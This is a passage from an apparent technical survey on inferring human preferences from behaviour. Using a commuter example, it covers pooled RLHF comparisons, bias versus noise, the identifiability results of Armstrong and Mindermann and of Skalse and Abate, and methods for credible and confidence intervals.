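*BECON* (2026), which trains agents under drifting preferences, varied the drift rate from 0.05 to 0.40 and found that the best rate depended on both the task and the measure of success. If we know what causes preferences to change, we can use that instead of time to predict them. In *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*, Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026) train a model that predicts a distribution of preferences from features of the context.

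A change in behaviour can also mean that a person has become more or less careful. *Active Inference with Reusable State-Dependent Value Profiles* (2025) compares a model that switches between sets of values with one that changes only choice precision. The switching model predicted choices better, even though its precision stayed at 5.0.

*Learning What Matters Now* (Cao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents Dynamic Preference Inference (DPI), which infers an agent's own preference weights without using any person's choices. This is a different problem from inferring people's preferences from mixed demonstrations. In one test, an agent in a food queue must decide whether to wait or cut in as its energy runs down. In another, it crosses a maze in which deadlines shorten, hazards appear and the penalty for moving grows.

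A neural network takes the agent's last few states as input and outputs a probability distribution over weights for the agent's objectives. At each step the agent samples eight weight vectors and acts on the one with the highest predicted utility. Training treats a vector as more probable when it gives more weight to objectives on which the agent expects high returns. This discourages the agent from pursuing what it can't currently get. The same rule would be a poor way to infer a person's wishes, because a commuter stuck in traffic may still care a lot about arriving on time.

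Cao and colleagues averaged their results over ten training runs with 200 test episodes each:

| Agent | Queue: success | Queue: return | Maze: success | Maze: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPI | 40% | 10.3 | 59% | 30.2 |
| Older method with rule-based weights | 25% | −3.5 | 0% | 10.4 |
| Trained only to succeed | 47% | −5.6 | 61% | −15.3 |
| Trained only for return | 1% | 15.0 | 0% | 85.6 |
| Told about events, with hand-written rules | 49% | 14.4 | 63% | 40.3 |

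DPI achieves a reasonable balance between success and return without being told when events happen, but an agent trained only to succeed, which infers no preferences, succeeds slightly more often. The inferred weights moved in line with the rewards after each event, which Cao and colleagues take as a sign that the weights are meaningful. Training directly encourages the weights to point in the same direction as the estimated returns, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. The study also had no true preference vector to compare the weights with, and no human participants.

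### Different tastes or different levels of care

A mixture model attributes disagreement to different preferences. We could instead assume that everyone has the same preferences and that some people choose more carefully than others. *Users as Annotators* (2025) makes this assumption about users who compare chatbot answers, and uses EM to estimate how attentive each user is.

In the paper's example, two explanations fit a user who picks one kind of answer 60% of the time. She may be fully attentive and prefer it 60% of the time, or she may always prefer it but be attentive only 20% of the time and toss a coin otherwise (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%). To tell these apart, the paper treats the underlying preference as universal and independent of any one user's attentiveness, and it adds prior knowledge about how attentive users tend to be.

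Assuming a common preference is risky when tastes differ. Suppose nine commuters always take the taxi and one always walks. If we fit one shared w and a separate β for each person, w ends up above 2/3 and the walker gets a β of 0. She is as consistent as the others, but the model represents her choices as random because she disagrees with them. Fitting a separate w and β for each person avoids this, but it requires many choices from each.

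If a teacher labels each demonstration as good or bad, there is less need to estimate skill. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) uses "mixed" to mean positive and negative examples of a single goal. Its algorithm, LEOPARD, learns a reward function that ranks good demonstrations above the agent's own behaviour and bad ones below it. It applies the Boltzmann formula to these rankings and can also use comparisons. Bad examples are informative if we know that they are bad. If an error-free teacher presents walking as the worst way to get to work, we can infer that her w is above 0.5. If we mistook the walk for a good example, we would infer a w below 4/11.

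The researchers tested LEOPARD in four simulated environments, with 16 runs for each. A program generated all the feedback from a known reward function, so the true goal was available for comparison and no people took part. With good demonstrations and comparisons, LEOPARD beat two older methods in all four environments. Adding bad demonstrations had mixed effects on the final reward:

| Environment | Good demonstrations only | Good and bad demonstrations |
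|---|---|---|
| Cliff Walking | 580 | 883 |
| Half Cheetah | 5,020 | 2,870 |
| Lunar Lander | −34 | −169 |
| Ant | 3,000 | 754 |

The gain in Cliff Walking is small compared with the variation between runs, and the researchers excluded as outliers three of the 16 runs that used only good demonstrations. The loss in Ant is much too large to be chance, but it could come from having fewer good demonstrations rather than from harm done by the bad ones, because the researchers divided a fixed budget between the types of feedback. The bad demonstrations also came from agents trained to do as badly as possible, and a real person's failed attempts would look different.

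### What pooled comparisons recover

RLHF developers usually train one reward model on comparisons pooled from many people, without recording whose preferences each answer reflects. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the answers but is missing from the data, such as the person's identity, the instructions she followed or her mood.

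They prove that, if every pair of options is equally likely to come up, the standard method ranks options by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins against the others. Suppose 60% of commuters have w = 1, 40% have w = 0, and none of them makes mistakes:

| Option | Comparisons won | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| A (taxi) | 60% | 6 |
| B (bus) | 50% | 6.6 |
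| C (walking) | 40% | 4 |

The pooled model ranks the taxi first, although the bus has the highest average utility. Each comparison counts as one vote, so a majority member's gain of 3 from taking the taxi instead of the bus counts as much as a minority member's loss of 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a chatbot for college applicants learns not to mention grants for poorer students because most of its users are well off.

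They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The ranking can be recovered if hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every option. The commuters violate this condition because their utilities for the taxi differ by 10 and their utilities for the bus differ by 1.

Correcting for disagreement can require throwing away data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) considers users whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. It proves that if there are more than three types of user, any training loss that reliably leads to the best policy must discard the comparisons on which the types disagree. The two types of commuter disagree about every pair, so discarding disagreements would leave none of their data.

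An even split between the two types is worse, because every option then wins half its comparisons, just as it would if a single person answered at random. But if we ask the commuters to choose the best of all three options, they never choose the bus, whereas a person answering at random would sometimes choose it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports a general argument by Chidambaram and colleagues that comparisons of two options may not be enough to separate groups with different preferences, and that answers about three options or other richer feedback may be needed. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that disagreement may reflect lasting differences between people, but may also come from people who had no clear preference and had to pick something.

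Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning (DPL) to detect hidden context. A DPL model estimates a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single utility. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and another outputs probabilities for a set of evenly spaced utility values. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the data affects how people judge the option. Whether DPL can detect this depends on the pattern of comparisons. For the evenly split commuters, the mean-and-variance version fits perfectly with three equal means and any variances, so it can't show that they disagree more strongly about the taxi than about the bus.

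They tested DPL on a public dataset of human comparisons between chatbot answers. For half of the data, raters had chosen the more helpful answer, and for the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers knew which instruction applied to each half but hid it from the combined model. The raters' true utilities were unknown. As a measure of hidden context, they calculated r², the share of the variation in utility that the answers themselves explain:

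| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², set of values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest for the combined data, so the mixture was detectable. But an r² of 0.53 indicates mixed data in one version and unmixed data in the other, so r² is hard to interpret without a comparison set known to reflect one objective. People with an ordinary pooled dataset usually don't have one.

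The distributions also helped when the objectives conflicted. The researchers measured how often each model rated a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot. A standard model trained on the combined data did so for 25% of the prompts. The DPL model with a set of values did so for 32% when judged by its average utility, but for 13% when judged by a pessimistic estimate from the bottom of each distribution. It picked the more helpful answer to harmless prompts 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the standard model.

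## What happens when behaviour is biased rather than noisy?

Suppose a commuter gives speed and cheapness equal weight (w = 0.5), but overrates speed by a factor of 2.5 whenever she chooses. Perhaps she pictures herself arriving late and forgets about the fare. The bus is her best option, worth 6.5 to her, while the taxi and walking are each worth 5. At the moment of choice, though, she goes by a different sum:

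felt utility = 2.5 × 0.5 × speed + 0.5 × cheapness = 1.25 × speed + 0.5 × cheapness

The taxi then feels worth 12.5, the bus 11.75 and walking 5. With β = 1, she takes the taxi on 68% of days and the bus on 32%, and almost never walks.

An algorithm that assumes only random noise solves βw = 1.25 and β(1 − w) = 0.5, which gives β = 1.75 and w = 0.71. These values fit perfectly because an unbiased commuter with them would make each choice as often as the biased one does. A machine that acts on the result will book taxis, leaving her 1.5 units of utility worse off per trip.

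More data makes the algorithm more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose her first 100 trips are 68 taxis and 32 buses. An unbiased commuter with w below 2/3 would take the bus more often than the taxi, and would take that many taxis at most once in 5,000 tries. So the algorithm can practically rule out her true weight. Nothing looks wrong with the fit. Mixing opposite preferences can make the fitted β collapse, but here it rises from 1 to 1.75, so she seems more careful than she is. New options don't help, because she overrates speed there too. Response times don't help either, because they depend on how large the gap between the options feels to her.

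If we knew the factor, we could correct for it. The inferred weights are in the ratio 2.5 to 1, and dividing by 2.5 gives equal weights. But other factors explain the record just as well, with β adjusted to match:

| How she counts speed | True w | Best option |
|---|---|---|
| At half its value | 0.83 | Taxi |
| At its full value | 0.71 | Taxi |
| At 2.5 times its value | 0.50 | Bus |
| At 5 times its value | 0.33 | Walking |

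### Why behaviour cannot separate preferences from irrationality

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that this problem is general. They model a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her skill, mistakes and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with her behaviour if together they produce exactly that behaviour.

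Even if an algorithm already knew what a person would do in every situation, so that further observation couldn't help, every reward function would still be compatible with her behaviour. This is because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and does what she does.

One natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They show that three absurd explanations are always among the simplest. For a commuter who takes the taxi when it rains and the bus when it is dry, these are:

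- **She wants nothing.** She mechanically follows the rule "taxi in the rain, otherwise bus".
- **She wants exactly what she does.** She earns a point for a taxi in the rain or a bus in the dry, and nothing for anything else, and she always takes the action that earns the most points.
- **She hates exactly what she does.** She loses a point for each of those actions, and she always takes the worst action available.

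The proof starts with the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function gives the person's behaviour and takes very little extra code. A few more lines turn the behaviour into any of the absurd explanations, so each of them is at most a few lines longer than the simplest pair.

A similar step turns any sensible explanation into its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and make the planner reverse the sign of any reward function it receives, the changes cancel and the behaviour stays the same. So "she wants a quick journey and is fairly good at getting one" is about as simple an explanation as "she wants a slow journey and is fairly bad at getting one".

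Whether an explanation takes only "a few lines" of code depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the sensible explanation takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages that can express these basic operations briefly. They also consider other measures of simplicity, but counting the program's running time doesn't help. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations above, but not a combination that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

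They also conjecture that sensible explanations are much more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation has to include the strength of every bias in every situation. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about what is rational, which differ between cultures and can change with the order of the questions. The conjecture is plausible, but the case against relying on simplicity doesn't depend on it. If a preference and its opposite are about equally simple, we can't use simplicity to choose between them.

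Acting on the wrong explanation can lead to very large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy a machine follows, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest possible. This is a worst case over all reward functions, including the one that penalises everything the person does, so we can infer little from it about the typical loss.

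### What assumptions about people can add

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference needs "normative assumptions", not that it is hopeless. These are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, which behaviour alone can't supply. People judge each other's preferences and biases all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

Ordinary preference vectors also contain a few assumptions. The weights are non-negative, sum to 1 and apply to a known list of objectives, while a positive β means that people tend towards what they want. These assumptions exclude all three absurd explanations, but they don't exclude a commuter who counts speed at 2.5 times its value. They make inference possible in the commuter example, but they aren't enough to make it correct.

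We could learn more about a person's preferences by looking at how they decide. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a strong hand that loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She may call because she wants the money and trusts the odds, or because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the winning pair. These preferences are opposites, but they lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she calculates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. We would still have to know what the program's variables stand for, which is much harder to work out for a brain.

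We could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. People would normally settle the question this way, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we make many normative assumptions when we interpret such behaviour. Advertising raises the same difficulty. When someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert, her purchase doesn't show whether the advert told her about something she wanted or overrode her preferences.

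### The ambiguity that remains when the model is right

Partial identifiability remains a problem even if we know exactly how a person turns preferences into behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows exactly how much ambiguity remains in tasks with many steps. Under the Boltzmann model, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour only if they differ by one or both of the following changes.

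Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step. The discount factor γ is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. If γ is 0.95 and Φ is 100 at a café and 0 elsewhere, a commuter who stops there on her way to the office gets a bonus of 95 for reaching the café and a penalty of 100 for leaving it. The penalty comes one step later, so it is discounted to 95 and cancels the bonus.

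Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of one action. If a bus is equally likely to be late or on time, we can add 5 to the reward for an on-time bus and subtract 5 from the reward for a late one without changing the average reward.

Neither change affects how the commuter ranks her policies, so the ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, but it can matter in a new one. If the bus becomes punctual nine times out of ten, the redistributed reward makes it look 4 units better than it is (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 5). Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard behavioural models can guarantee safe transfer to new environments. The ambiguity would be greater if people never made errors, as with the commuter who always takes the taxi.

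### How far a small modelling error can move the answer

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct one gives nearly correct preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) give two answers in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the gap between real and assumed behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of each choice's real probability divided by the model's probability for it, averaged over the choices a person makes. It is 0 when the real and assumed probabilities are identical.

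Their Theorem 2 shows that even a slightly wrong model of behaviour can lead to badly wrong inferred preferences when people choose from a continuous range, such as the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model, any record of behaviour and any divergence above zero, there is a person whose behaviour is within that divergence of the model but whose inferred preferences have a squared error more than half the largest possible.

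They construct this person by giving her a strong attraction to tiny intervals around the actions in the record. In their example, she picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ between 0 and 1 says whether she prefers low or high numbers. Her true θ is close to 0, so she likes low numbers, but she is a billion times more drawn to a tiny interval near 1 than the model assumes. If the record contains a single choice from that interval, the algorithm infers that θ is close to 1.

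For the divergence to stay small, the interval must be so narrow that she almost never picks a number from it. The theorem therefore relies on a record that would hardly ever occur, and Hong and colleagues call the construction adversarial and unlikely in practice. The construction also doesn't work for the commuter's three options, because a strong attraction to the taxi would make her take it much more often, producing a large divergence.

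Theorem 3 is the good news:

expected squared error ≤ (2 ÷ c) × divergence

The divergence here is measured at the person's true preferences, and c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Under this assumption, the logarithm of a choice's probability, plotted against the preference parameter, curves downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least c. Once a choice starts to become less likely as the parameter rises, it can't become more likely again.

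The published proof has a gap. It drops one term as if it were a divergence, which is never negative, but the term averages over choices made under the true preferences while comparing probabilities under the inferred ones, so it can be negative. With unlimited data, the bound still follows from a simpler argument. The wrong model can't fit the data better than the true one, so moving from the true parameter to the best-fitting one improves the fit by at most the divergence. By log-concavity, the fit worsens by at least (c ÷ 2) × distance² as we move away from the best-fitting parameter, so the true parameter must be close to it.

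The bound is uninformative for the commuter who overrates speed. If the algorithm fixes β at 1, it infers a w of about 0.75 when the true value is 0.5, an error of 0.25. The divergence is 0.76 and c is about 2.2, so the theorem guarantees only that the error is below 0.84. But w lies between 0 and 1, so the error can't be above 0.5 anyway. The bound becomes informative only when the model is already fairly accurate. A falling bound also doesn't mean that every improvement to the model reduces the error, although Hong and colleagues describe the result that way.

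Log-concavity can fail in simple cases. In a counterexample from the paper, an agent crosses a grid of nine squares, and going up is best when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. The standard model of risk aversion also violates log-concavity, because the predicted share of gambles falls and then rises as risk aversion increases. A weighted sum with a fixed β satisfies the condition.

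### Tests with simulated and human bias

Hong and colleagues also derive bounds for particular biases, but these can be extremely loose. One bound covers people who discount the future more than the model assumes. In the paper's grid worlds, an agent has five possible actions and can earn a reward of 3. If the model assumes a discount factor of 0.98 and the true one is 0.97, the bound on the divergence is 500. Someone who always takes the same action has a divergence of only 1.6 from a model that picks among the five actions at random. The experiments are therefore better evidence than these bounds.

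In the three grid worlds, the agent could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or try to reach a goal worth 3. There was lava on the way to the goal, and each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some simulated agents underestimated this chance and headed for the goal too readily. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. The algorithm assumed that the agents had neither bias when it inferred the goal's value. In all three worlds, small divergences from this assumption led to small errors in the inferred value.

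The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The algorithm had to infer the pad's position from the actions of simulated players, who either misjudged the power of their engines or hadn't finished learning the game.

In a test with human data, the researchers recorded ten people playing and trained a single policy to imitate them all. The players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then started with a near-optimal model of the player and blended in increasing amounts of the imitation policy. As the model came closer to the human policy, the error in the inferred position fell.

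The game determines the true goal in this test, whereas the true goal is usually unknown in human data. But every blend is a step straight towards the correct answer, which researchers trying to model an unknown bias don't have. They might improve their model's fit in common situations and still miss the bias that distorts the inference. The imitation also pools ten players, so the test doesn't show how well the method works for an individual.

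### Why another analysis reaches a gloomier verdict

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that very mild misspecification of the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. They also show that, under the Boltzmann model, the error stays within a limit ε if and only if the person always behaves as the model would with a reward function at most ε away from her own.

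The commuter who overrates speed behaves exactly as the Boltzmann model predicts for an imaginary commuter with a w of 0.71 and a higher β. The error in the inference is therefore the distance between her real preferences and those of the imaginary commuter. How far her behaviour is from error-free choice doesn't matter in itself.

To measure that distance, Skalse and Abate use a metric called STARC. It removes any differences due to potential shaping and redistribution, rescales both reward functions to a length of 1, and takes half the distance between them. A result of 0 means that they rank all policies the same way, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite ways. For one-off choices like the commuter's, we subtract the average utility of the three options from each utility and then rescale. The distance between w = 0.5 and w = 0.71 is then 0.54. (Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the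 distance between nearly unrelated reward functions, although by their formula perpendicular ones are 0.71 apart.)

Their most striking result is that if the assumed discount factor differs from the real one at all, no standard model can guarantee an error below 0.5. Suppose two commuters both discount by 0.95 and differ only in that one has the café bonus of 95 and penalty of 100. The bonus and penalty cancel at 0.95, so the commuters behave identically, and an algorithm that assumes a factor of 0.99 infers the same reward function for both. But at 0.99 the bonus and penalty don't cancel, and the route through the café is worth 4 units less to the commuter who has them (95 − 0.99 × 100). If the bonus and penalty were a thousand times larger, the difference would be 4,000. However close the assumed factor is to the real one, some pair of commuters differs enough that the inferred reward function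 is badly wrong for at least one of them.

The same happens when a model is slightly wrong about the effects of actions. Skalse and Abate describe two reward functions that both favour moving right on a slippery floor, where an agent often slides diagonally. On a floor with good grip, one favours moving right and the other left. If we watch someone on the slippery floor and assume it has good grip, we can't tell which of the two reward functions she has.

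They also prove that a tiny change in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. Someone who very slightly likes speed and someone who very slightly dislikes it both choose almost at random, so a small change in how often they take the taxi makes one look like the other. Considering only large reward functions doesn't solve this, because most of a reward function's size can come from potential shaping, which doesn't affect behaviour.

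The two analyses differ mainly in what they allow and what they measure:

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible preferences | A set of parameters with a single best fit | Any reward function, unless the analyst restricts them |
| Measure of error | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how policies rank |
| Type of guarantee | Average over records | Worst case over reward functions |
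| Slightly wrong discount factor | Bound on the error shrinks with the mistake | No useful guarantee |

Skalse and Abate object that squared distance is a poor measure of how much two reward functions differ. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand puts it far from the original, but it still ranks every policy the same way. Two tiny reward functions can be almost identical by this measure and yet rank policies in opposite ways. Skalse and Abate also object that real data seldom have a single best fit, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds.

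These objections are weaker for a preference vector. Its weights sum to 1, so nobody can multiply them by a thousand. And a commuter can't have a hidden bonus of 95 for reaching a café unless reaching cafés is one of the objectives. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, provided that the restricted set still includes the true one. Squared distance is still a poor measure of how much an error matters, though, because that depends on whether the error crosses a border between policy regions.

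A disadvantage of the restriction is that it makes the inferred weights sensitive to errors in β. Skalse and Abate report that the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β, because a wrong β only rescales the inferred reward function and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But weights that must sum to 1 can't be rescaled, so the best-fitting w for the commuter with 19 taxis and one bus ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, depending on the assumed β.

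### Getting the type of bias right

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with a range of biases to see how much a correct model of those biases helps to infer their preferences. Some were short-sighted, some were too optimistic, some overestimated their control over chance events, and some weighed losses differently from gains. The researchers used simulations because anyone who misjudged a real person's biases would also misjudge whether the inference had succeeded.

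When the algorithm wrongly assumed that a biased person was Boltzmann-rational, its inference was sometimes worse than if it had ignored her behaviour. This can happen after only ten trips. Suppose w is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and the commuter who overrates speed takes seven taxis and three buses. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 and no bias lowers the probability of her true weight, 0.5, from 33% to about 0.05%.

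In many cases, assuming the right type of bias was enough, even when the assumed strength was wrong. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a limited planning horizon, gave better results than the Boltzmann assumption. The commuter example shows why approximate knowledge can be enough. If we know that she overrates speed but not by how much, a machine will correctly book the bus with any assumed factor between 1.25 and about 4.4.

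Chan and colleagues also found that some biases make inference easier when the algorithm models them correctly. They simulated a driver merging into traffic, with four equally likely settings for the driver's preferences. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the same two cars whatever their preferences, so an observer learned almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Watching them was about as informative as ruling out two of the four settings.

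In small, randomly generated decision problems, every bias except the distorted view of gains and losses had at least one strength at which inference was better than with a rational person. But these results use the best of several strengths tried for each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse. A known bias can also help with some people and hinder with others, because it moves the borders between policy regions. For error-free commuters who count speed at 2.5 times its value, the borders are at 0.19 and 0.44 instead of 0.36 and 0.67. Someone with w = 0.3 now takes the bus, so we know her weight is between 0.19 and 0.44, whereas before we knew only that it was below 0.36. Someone with w = 0.5 now takes the taxi, so we know only that her weight is above 0.44, whereas before we knew it was between 0.36 and 0.67.

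The people in these experiments were all simulated, each with a single bias that the researchers had specified. Real people combine several biases, some of which nobody has described yet, so the types of bias they have are harder to identify correctly.

### Learning biases and allowing for them

An algorithm could learn a person's bias instead of having it specified in advance. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, using a neural network as the planner. The network can start close to noisy rationality and then adapt to the person's systematic errors, or it can learn from tasks in which her preferences are already known. Both approaches add the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. But the gain over assuming Boltzmann-rational behaviour was very small. Chan and colleagues report that Shah's team attributed this to the network, which was a less reliable planner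 than an exact calculation. The result therefore doesn't show how well a better planner would do.

A model can also be wrong about the options a person had. Rachel Freedman and colleagues showed in 2020 that this mistake is sometimes catastrophic. Suppose a commuter with w = 0.55 travels during a bus strike. She takes a taxi, worth 5.5 to her, rather than walk, worth 4.5. An algorithm that has no data on the strike and assumes error-free choice infers that she prefers the taxi to the bus, and therefore that w is at least 2/3. When the buses return, it books taxis, and each trip leaves her 1.05 units worse off. She made no mistake, and unlike a bias in her judgement, the algorithm's error is easy to fix once someone checks whether the buses were running.

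If we can't model a person's mistakes, we can still limit how costly we think they are, and keep every preference vector that fits. This does not require her to be an optimal demonstrator. Suppose a commuter always takes the taxi, and we assume that her choice is at most m units worse than her best option. Then 10w must be at least 6 + w − m, so w is at least (6 − m) ÷ 9. (The comparison with walking gives a weaker limit for the values of m used here.)

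With m = 0, the range is 0.67 to 1, as before. With m = 1, it starts at 0.56. If the commuter with w = 0.5 overrates speed by a factor of 2.5 but makes no random errors, she always takes the taxi and loses 1.5 units each time. The range therefore includes her true weight only if m is at least 1.5, and nothing in her choices shows that m should be that large. With m = 1.5, the range runs from 0.5 to 1, so it no longer determines whether a machine should book her the taxi or the bus.

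## How can the uncertainty of an inferred preference vector be measured?

For the commuter who takes the taxi every day, an estimate such as w = 0.83 doesn't show how many other weights would explain her choices. An algorithm could report a range or a probability distribution instead of a single vector. How wide the range should be depends heavily on what we assume about her mistakes.

### Keeping every vector that fits

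If people never make mistakes, each choice puts a hard constraint on the weights. When a person picks an option with scores s and rejects one with scores r, her weights w must satisfy

w · (s − r) ≥ 0

where the dot means multiplying each weight by the difference in scores on its objective and adding the results. The vectors that satisfy all these inequalities form the consistent set. To find the lowest and highest value that each weight can take, we solve two linear programs per objective, which a computer can do quickly even for thousands of choices.

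Listing a separate range for each weight loses information. Suppose a person's choices show only that her three weights satisfy a ≥ b ≥ c. Then a lies between 1/3 and 1, b between 0 and 1/2, and c between 0 and 1/3. The vector (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) is within all three ranges but violates a ≥ b, so a program should store the inequalities as well.

In a task with many steps, the rejected alternatives are whole courses of action, and there are too many to list. Convex hull value iteration avoids listing them but needs a lot of memory, because it stores every policy that is best for some preference vector. The number of these policies can grow quickly with the number of objectives.

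Noise is a bigger problem, because one mistaken bus ride among 19 taxi rides shrinks the set of preference vectors consistent with the record to a single point. The inferred preferences then look certain, even though the record should leave us unsure.

### Giving each vector a probability

A posterior allows for mistakes. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought this approach to IRL, combining prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a distribution over reward functions. With the Boltzmann model and a preference vector w, the posterior is proportional to

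prior(w) × the product, over all recorded actions, of exp(β × Q(action; w)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q; w) over the available actions

Here Q is the expected total utility if the person takes an action and then acts as well as possible. For a single trip to work, Q is the utility of the option.

With few objectives, we can calculate this for every vector on a grid. In steps of 0.01 there are 101 vectors for two objectives and 5,151 for three, but about 4.6 million for five. For larger problems, programs use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampling, which in its simplest form works like this:

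1. Start from any vector and calculate the product above.
2. Make a small random change to the vector and calculate the product again.
3. If the product went up, keep the new vector. If it went down, keep the new vector with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one, and otherwise go back.
4. Record the current vector and repeat from step 2, usually thousands of times.

As the number of recorded vectors grows, the fraction in any region approaches that region's posterior probability. The range that holds the middle 95% of the recorded values of w is a 95% credible interval. Step 2 takes the most computation, because in a task with many steps each new vector requires solving the task again to find Q.

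### Four intervals from the same 20 trips

For the record of 19 taxis and one bus, the simplest interval uses a normal approximation. If the fitted probability of a taxi is p and there are n trips, the standard error of w is

1 ÷ (9β × √(n × p × (1 − p)))

With n = 20 and p = 0.95, this comes to 0.114 ÷ β. If we take β = 10 as known, the best estimate is 0.70, with a 95% interval of ± 0.02. If we take β = 1 instead, the best estimate is 0.99, with an interval of ± 0.22. Each interval excludes the other estimate, so an analyst who picks a β and reports only one interval leaves out most of the uncertainty.

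Other methods give somewhat different intervals, even when they use the same β:

| Method | 95% interval if β = 10 | 95% interval if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.77 to 1.22 |
| Likelihood | 0.68 to 0.73 | 0.82 to 1 |
| Posterior with a uniform prior | 0.68 to 0.74 | 0.81 to 1 |
| Bootstrap | 0.69 to 1 | 0.86 to 1 |

The likelihood interval contains every weight that makes the record at least 15% as probable as the best-fitting weight does. This cut-off comes from large-sample theory. The interval takes little more computation than the normal approximation and doesn't have to be symmetric.

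The bootstrap repeatedly draws 20 trips from the record at random, with replacement, and estimates w from each draw. The interval covers the middle 95% of these estimates. The method doesn't need a formula for the standard error, but it works badly here because the single bus ride is missing from 36% of the resampled records, and for those the best estimate is w = 1 whatever β is. So at β = 10 the interval stretches to 1, although a commuter with w = 1 and β = 10 would almost never take the bus.

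### When the choice precision is unknown

To include our uncertainty about β, we can calculate a joint posterior over w and β and then average over β. If every w is equally likely beforehand and β has a log-uniform prior between 1 and 10, the 95% interval for w is 0.70 to 0.99, with a median of 0.83. This interval is about five times as wide as the one for β = 10 and contains the best estimates for both β = 10 and β = 1.

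More trips of the same kind would hardly narrow the interval. If the commuter took 1,900 taxis and 100 buses, it would still be about 0.71 to 0.99, because we can't separate β from w using such a record. Our prior for β therefore sets the width. If we allowed β up to 100, the interval for the original 20 trips would start at 0.68.

### Near the edge of the range

The normal approximation for β = 1 gives an interval that extends to 1.22, although a weight can't exceed 1. Cutting the interval off at 1 doesn't fix the approximation, because estimates near either end of the range aren't distributed symmetrically around the true weight. The approximation also fails when the data are too one-sided. A commuter with w = 0.7 and β = 10 has a 38% chance of never taking the bus in 20 trips. The fitted probability of taking a taxi is then almost 1, and the standard error formula gives a value that is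 far too large.

Likelihood intervals and posteriors work better because they include only possible weights. Testing each candidate weight in turn is more reliable but slower. We calculate the probability that a commuter with that weight would take at least as many taxis as in the record, and the probability that she would take at most as many. We keep the weight unless one of these probabilities is below 2.5%. For 19 taxis and one bus, we keep weights from 0.68 to 0.74 if β = 10 and from 0.79 to 1 if β = 1. If there is no formula for the probabilities, we can estimate them by simulating records for each weight, which takes more computing.

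When all 20 trips are by taxi, a lower limit on w is more useful than an estimate with a margin of error. With β = 10, we can say with 95% confidence that w is at least 0.69.

### Intervals for a person's ranking

Many applications need a ranking of options rather than the weights behind it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) calculates confidence intervals for each item's rank for a particular user. Each user compares only some pairs of items, so the method also uses other users' comparisons, assuming that a few hidden features explain most of everyone's tastes.

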